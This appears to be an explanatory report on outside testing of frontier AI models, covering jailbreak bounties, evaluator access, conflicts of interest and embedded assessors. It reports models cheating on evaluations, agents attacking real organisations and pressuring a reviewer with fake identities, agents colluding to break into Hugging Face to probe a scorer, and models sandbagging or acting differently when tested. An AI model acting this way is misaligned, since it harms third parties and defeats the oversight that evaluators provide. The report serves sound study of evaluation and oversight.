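Automated attackers may make up for some of the loss. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and tested it against GPT-5.1 in a recreated version of the late-2025 contest, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports. The gap is large, though the human figure probably understates what people can do if it comes from the contest itself, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part and entrants divided their time among 13 models.

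Gray Swan also uses human entrants' attacks from the Arena to train Shade, an automated attacker that it offers to companies. Reflection commissioned a test of its Beam model using Shade, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Shade succeeded in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios but in most of the others. A contestant's new technique can therefore remain useful long after the contest, though the prize rules provide no further payment for it.

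### Developers that pay for tests of their own models

Developers fund the prizes, supply the models and buy Gray Swan's other services. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes. Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest and advised on its design, and its model came first. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper.

There are good reasons to think the result is genuine. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking, and in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Claude models had also done best in spring 2025, when the British and American institutes coordinated the judging. Involvement didn't guarantee a good result either, since about half of the rerun attacks worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier even though Amazon had helped design the late-2025 scenarios.

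Sponsors are more likely to influence which risks get a contest at all. Companies that want to sell agents have an interest in fixing prompt injection because it puts customers off. They have less reason to pay for a public ranking of, for example, how readily models flatter vulnerable users, so such risks may be left out even if the contests are fair.

Gray Swan now pays for some public testing itself. For its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of safety comparisons launched in December 2026, it promises full editorial control and a published conflict-of-interest policy. This removes the sponsors from those comparisons, but the company still depends on some of the same developers for business. Public or charitable money for contest prizes would address the problem more directly.

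### OpenAI's Kaggle contest and 0DIN

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, for previously unknown flaws in its model gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download this model, so entrants could test it on their own computers without an account that OpenAI might suspend. They also had more freedom to choose what to look for than in the Arena, which uses fixed scenarios. This freedom makes unexpected findings more likely but requires expert judges, whom OpenAI drew from its own staff and other laboratories. The contest targeted only one model, so it couldn't compare developers. OpenAI couldn't fix copies that people had already downloaded, so the findings were mainly useful for later models and for people building products on this one.

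The browser developer Mozilla launched 0DIN in 2024. It is an open-ended bounty rather than a contest, but it also covers many companies' models. According to Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026), it pays for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data, and the rewards depend on severity and impact. A tester could therefore earn money for a jailbreak that the model's own developer wouldn't pay for.

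0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them all on each new model. Hall reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, and that 11 worked on Claude Fable 5 in a test that ended early. Old findings therefore remain useful, because a developer can see whether a weakness has survived into its next model. But developers may have trained their models against known techniques, so a falling count doesn't show that new jailbreaks have become equally hard to find. 0DIN also markets a scanner for testing models against known attacks, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise those that still work.

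## Early access for evaluators before a model is released

Bounties and contests mostly test whether people can get a model to break its rules. Before releasing a model, developers also need to know what it could do without safeguards, and whether it might do harm that nobody asked for. To find out, they give a few outside organisations early access, often to a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

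Much of the best-known work comes from four evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, and Apollo Research specialises in deceptive behaviour by models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies.

### Who gets access, and to what

Evaluators usually get access through an agreement with the developer. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists AISI, CAISI and METR among the company's outside testers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. OpenAI has also invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models, in *Early access for safety testing*.

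Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of this access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model, some of its own test results and, where needed, a guarantee that it would not retain their data. Groups that tested cyber and biological risks got the model both with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read its chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. This text can reveal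 that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

The same evaluator may get different access from different companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The evaluators could read the full chain of thought of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of GPT-5, so they had less evidence for judging whether GPT-5 behaved well for the wrong reasons. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final model, a "railfree" version and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

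Some evaluators also see safeguards that are still under development. LLMBase, a website that covers AI models, reports that AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards between May and August 2025. AISI also had model versions with some protections removed and could see how OpenAI's internal monitoring responded. It sent more than a dozen reports that led to engineering fixes, better enforcement or new classifier training. Evaluators who can switch off some layers of protection can find a weakness that those layers would hide from a bounty hunter, who has to get through every layer of the finished product at once.

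OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of testing the model. Before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss, it retrained a copy to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI showed assessors its procedure and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to their recommendations and gave reasons for those it rejected. This process resembles peer review more than red-teaming, and its value depends on the quality of the records the company shares.

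### Who can stop publication

OpenAI requires evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and has published excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Anything produced with a non-public model counts as confidential. A model stops being non-public when OpenAI releases it. But OpenAI may never release the version without safeguards, so it could keep control over results from some of the most revealing tests. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, with an exception for trade secrets.

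METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under similar conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review would only protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

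OpenAI has some reason to keep to such an understanding, because METR could refuse to work with it again. But the public might never learn why METR had refused. According to the published excerpts, the terms of the contract are confidential too, so an evaluator might not be free to say that OpenAI had blocked its report. It would help to add a clause letting evaluators announce that a report exists and that the company has withheld approval, which they could do without revealing technical secrets.

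### Who pays whom

OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results. Anthropic says only that it may fund third-party evaluations.

| Evaluator | Payment from developers | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None for its evaluations | Free model use from developers; donations, including from AISI; a contract with the European AI Office |
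| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a fair market fee | No other grants or investments from companies it evaluates |
| AISI | Public body | Privileged access from developers |
| CAISI | Public body | Access from developers; Anthropic has promised the US government staff and computing time |

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it describes the free model use as significant. Barnes wrote in an earlier METR fundraising post that the organization was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

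Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome, and it doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

The objection to paid evaluation is that the evaluator will want to be hired again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from each of four developers. If a harsh report makes one of them 20 percentage points more likely to leave, that report costs the evaluator an expected $100,000 a year. A fee that doesn't depend on results secures payment for the current report, but the developer can still choose not to hire the evaluator again.

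Refusing the fee removes this incentive, but free model access can create another. Barnes gave it as an example when acknowledging that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Some developers provide access continuously for research, so METR could lose that as well as an evaluation if it fell out with them.

Money is probably easier to replace than access. In AISI's hardest cyber test, a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 100 such runs would cost about $16,800. Donors could cover that, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refused. METR's policy therefore makes it more independent than a paid evaluator, but the developer keeps its strongest means of pressure, which is control over access. The policy also has a drawback, because METR competes with AI companies for staff, and Barnes said that fundraising limited its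 recruiting.

Companies also pay their financial auditors, who face a similar conflict of interest. But a listed company generally has to be audited, so if it drops an awkward auditor it must hire another, whereas an AI developer under a voluntary arrangement can drop an awkward evaluator without finding a replacement. A right of access would therefore do more for evaluators' independence than a ban on fees.

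Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so the institutes don't need to find customers. They still rely largely on voluntary access, but a developer would find it riskier to shut them out because governments have other powers. The US government used one of these powers in June 2026, when it put export controls on two Anthropic models. Governments also have interests, such as attracting AI companies, that could make an institute reluctant to embarrass a developer.

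Evaluators can also depend on each other. After an incident during its own testing in July 2026, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. AISI is one of METR's donors, which METR discloses. The donation needn't affect the review, but it is the kind of conflict of interest that METR avoids with AI companies.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with several months for GPT-4. According to an estimate in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), independent evaluators used to get about five weeks before a launch and now sometimes get as little as five days.

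Five days may be enough to run an existing test. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to complete AISI's hardest cyber test, so an evaluator could complete only two such runs in sequence, but could do many in parallel. The work that follows is harder to speed up. Somebody has to read what the model did, decide whether a success was genuine and repeat the runs that went wrong.

New tests take much longer to prepare. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure that cyber test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and an OpenAI model solved it the first time AISI used it. An evaluator with a short window has to rely on tests prepared for earlier models. Those tests may be too easy for a much stronger model, with no time to build a harder one before the launch.

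Government evaluators in the United States may now get more time. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

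The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still take part. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Officials decide which models are covered through a classified process that measures cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its biology capabilities might not qualify. The framework gives no extra time to METR or Apollo.

### Promises to governments and the EU's code

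Anthropic made its own promises to the US government on 30 June 2026, as the export controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains four commitments:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.
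- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The promise to share safeguards is the most useful addition, because a model's risk depends on what it can do and how well its safeguards work. CAISI had just tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards in this way. But Anthropic did not promise a minimum number of days, state how much computing power it would provide or commit to letting the government publish its findings. It also did not say who decides whether a model advances capabilities enough to qualify.

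Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disliked the government's case-by-case decisions and were pressing it to codify a review process. With clear rules, developers would know when they could launch a model. The rules could also guarantee evaluators a minimum testing period, if the government asked for one.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable.

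Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, which is far more favourable to evaluators than the approval right in OpenAI's contracts. But the terms on free access and publication apply once a model is on the market, so they don't guarantee free access before release. The code also doesn't define an adequate number of evaluators.

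### Dangerous capabilities

AISI's December 2026 report on two OpenAI models shows what evaluators can learn by testing with safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test simulated the protected network of a fictional research company. AISI had not planted a way in. It told each model only to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave no further help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

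The successful models did original security research during their runs, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

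AISI calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do, because a larger budget or human guidance might improve it. But the test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off one Windows protection, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence that the models' abilities increased sharply, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a well-defended company.

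Another outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a similar jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.

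The bounties described earlier wouldn't reward any of these findings. A model that breaks into a simulated network with its safeguards off hasn't been jailbroken, and OpenAI can't patch the ability as it would a software flaw. But such findings help a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a level none of its earlier models had reached, and says it strengthened its protections accordingly.

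### Cheating and actions outside the test

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. As a result, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

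| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Although METR discovered the cheating independently, its reassuring conclusion relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

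AISI's *Blog* reports that the institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem extends beyond METR's tasks. In one evaluation, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, AISI caught a model running code on an outside service to try to reach its evaluation systems.

A more serious case followed in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so the models could download tools. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

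AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

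Neither model was strictly unreleased by then, but AISI had versions that no customer could buy. The case matters for early access because the evaluators created the danger themselves, by giving capable agents an open connection and too little supervision. OpenAI reports that a configuration mistake at Irregular also let models reach the internet during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate. AISI has since promised tighter network controls and monitoring during each run. Developers now have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to be selective about who gets a model without safeguards.

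AISI then built a test based on the incident. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models. At the launch that month, OpenAI had described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many serious flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary work but worse under pressure to finish a hard cyber task, and OpenAI's average would not have revealed the worse behavior.

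### Models that notice the test

All these findings depend on a model behaving in tests roughly as it would in use. Souly and colleagues also studied whether models could distinguish testing from use, and AISI has since extended its sabotage tests to pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without monitors detecting it when instructed to do so. OpenAI has seen this mainly under such instructions, but it also reports that the model's chain of thought is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information.

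Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could look harmless to evaluators and act differently after release. Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to catch this, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings.

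METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches obvious misbehaviour would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since training might have taught the model to avoid detection. An evaluator with only a few weeks of access to a finished model could not tell hidden misbehaviour from a real improvement. METR says it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

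## Evaluators given access inside the companies

METR briefly had deep access to OpenAI in summer 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, work in its offices and read internal records of the attack. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to some of its records, systems and staff.

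### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

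The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the expected answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

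In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in anyway, largely because they expected the results to help other agents.

An evaluator with ordinary pre-release access could not have established any of this. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it would probably never have reached an outside tester. The behaviour also depended on many agents running at once on OpenAI's own systems, and the evidence of motive was in raw chains of thought that customers never see. AISI's incident the same month shows that outside tests can reveal similar tendencies, but only OpenAI's records could show what happened there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research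 centre GovAI, argues more generally that outside evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern models internally.

OpenAI at first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts. Because OpenAI had chosen the data, the investigators tested its coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

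Three people could not read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes, often missed the most important findings and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Sol had also powered about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Greenblatt later described the output of these AI analysts as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The broad figures are probably sound, because the investigators could check them against the data in several ways, but their accounts of what individual agents did and why are less certain.

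The investigation was also limited to seven agreed questions. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes would help, or the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. METR had argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess the planned countermeasures. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

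OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could describe the terms of their work. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment apart from the free credits. The investigators acknowledge they knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

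### The September pledges and Anthropic's first steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to have independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

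Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models and test their alignment and safeguards. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The two companies were still working out the details at the time of the announcement.

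More than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the same day setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under these conditions, no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. A direct fee can meet the last condition. The condition on other business may be harder for Accenture to meet, because it makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involves Claude, Accenture has a reason to protect Claude's reputation.

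METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, comes closest to the original promise. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to the access Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

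Anthropic can still ask METR to remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

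Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic divides its outside assessors into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Assessors in the middle tier get less access but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell is right that six people can't vouch for a whole company, but they can investigate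 a few well-chosen questions. The Hugging Face team accomplished a lot in six days with only three people.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. They include Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of models' internal workings). Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of each task at length.

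| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
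| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and results, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

In a reinforcement learning run, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run, to look for when a bad habit appeared. That question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. It has also preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to a broader test of the company's monitoring, but they haven't settled the scope.

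Of the projects with a published team size and length, Apollo Research's is the largest. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's plan to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports.

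Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a longer assessment in early 2027. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

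Goodfire's position is unusual among the four because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an independent report.

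### Rules on what assessors may publish

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and OpenAI can request redactions. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the approval right METR accepted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

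Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the Safety and Security Committee will get the full results. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep information about unreleased models from its competitors. But under this rule, the Hugging Face investigators could have published almost nothing about the internal model behind 95% of the attackers.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the reports,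 but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

### Short of employee-level access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

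Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what assessors can examine. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed. METR wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, but its task is limited to one training run.

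OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims.

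Some of OpenAI's restrictions are reasonable. Any company would screen outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models, and a six-week review of alignment tests doesn't require seeing every internal message. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Anthropic's agreement with METR a month earlier shows that a developer can offer something close to it. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it would be fair to judge the company on whether it gives evaluators broader access in the 2027 follow-up projects.

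The choice of tasks may matter more than the access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it gives them, and how well aligned its models are. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and parts of monitoring. None of the announced tasks focuses on security controls and permissions, even though a shared software repository allowed the agents to find each other in July.

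### The October firings and what staff can say

Employees can tell assessors where to look, but only if they feel safe doing so. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The newsletter thezvi, which is critical of OpenAI, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing that information, and that nobody lost their job for raising safety concerns.

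The researchers believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy and that the stated reasons were a pretext. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

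The public evidence isn't enough to establish which account is right. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, and any company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. Either way, the effect on other staff is much the same. A researcher who notices a problem knows that three colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs, but not exactly which actions led to it. Staying silent is safer than speaking to an assessor, which could end that researcher's career at OpenAI and brings little personal reward.

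OpenAI could reduce this risk by listing the kinds of information that staff may share with an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows the list in good faith. This would give employees something like the safe harbour that bounty programmes offer testers. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues, which is a start, but a written promise of protection would be stronger.

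Balesni has also said that in the week of the firings, before the November agreements, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

### The White House deadline for outside auditors

The companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitment under the Accord to have its safety controls independently assessed.

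Under deadlines the White House set on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors should check against.

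OpenAI's current assessors can't report in full by the end of the year, because Transluce will finish its six weeks in mid-January and Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March. Their work also isn't an audit of safety controls, since they mostly study how models behave. An auditor under the Accord could do that audit by checking whether a company did what its safety policies require, if the January standards are specific enough to show when a company has failed.

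## Unpaid testing by independent researchers and volunteers

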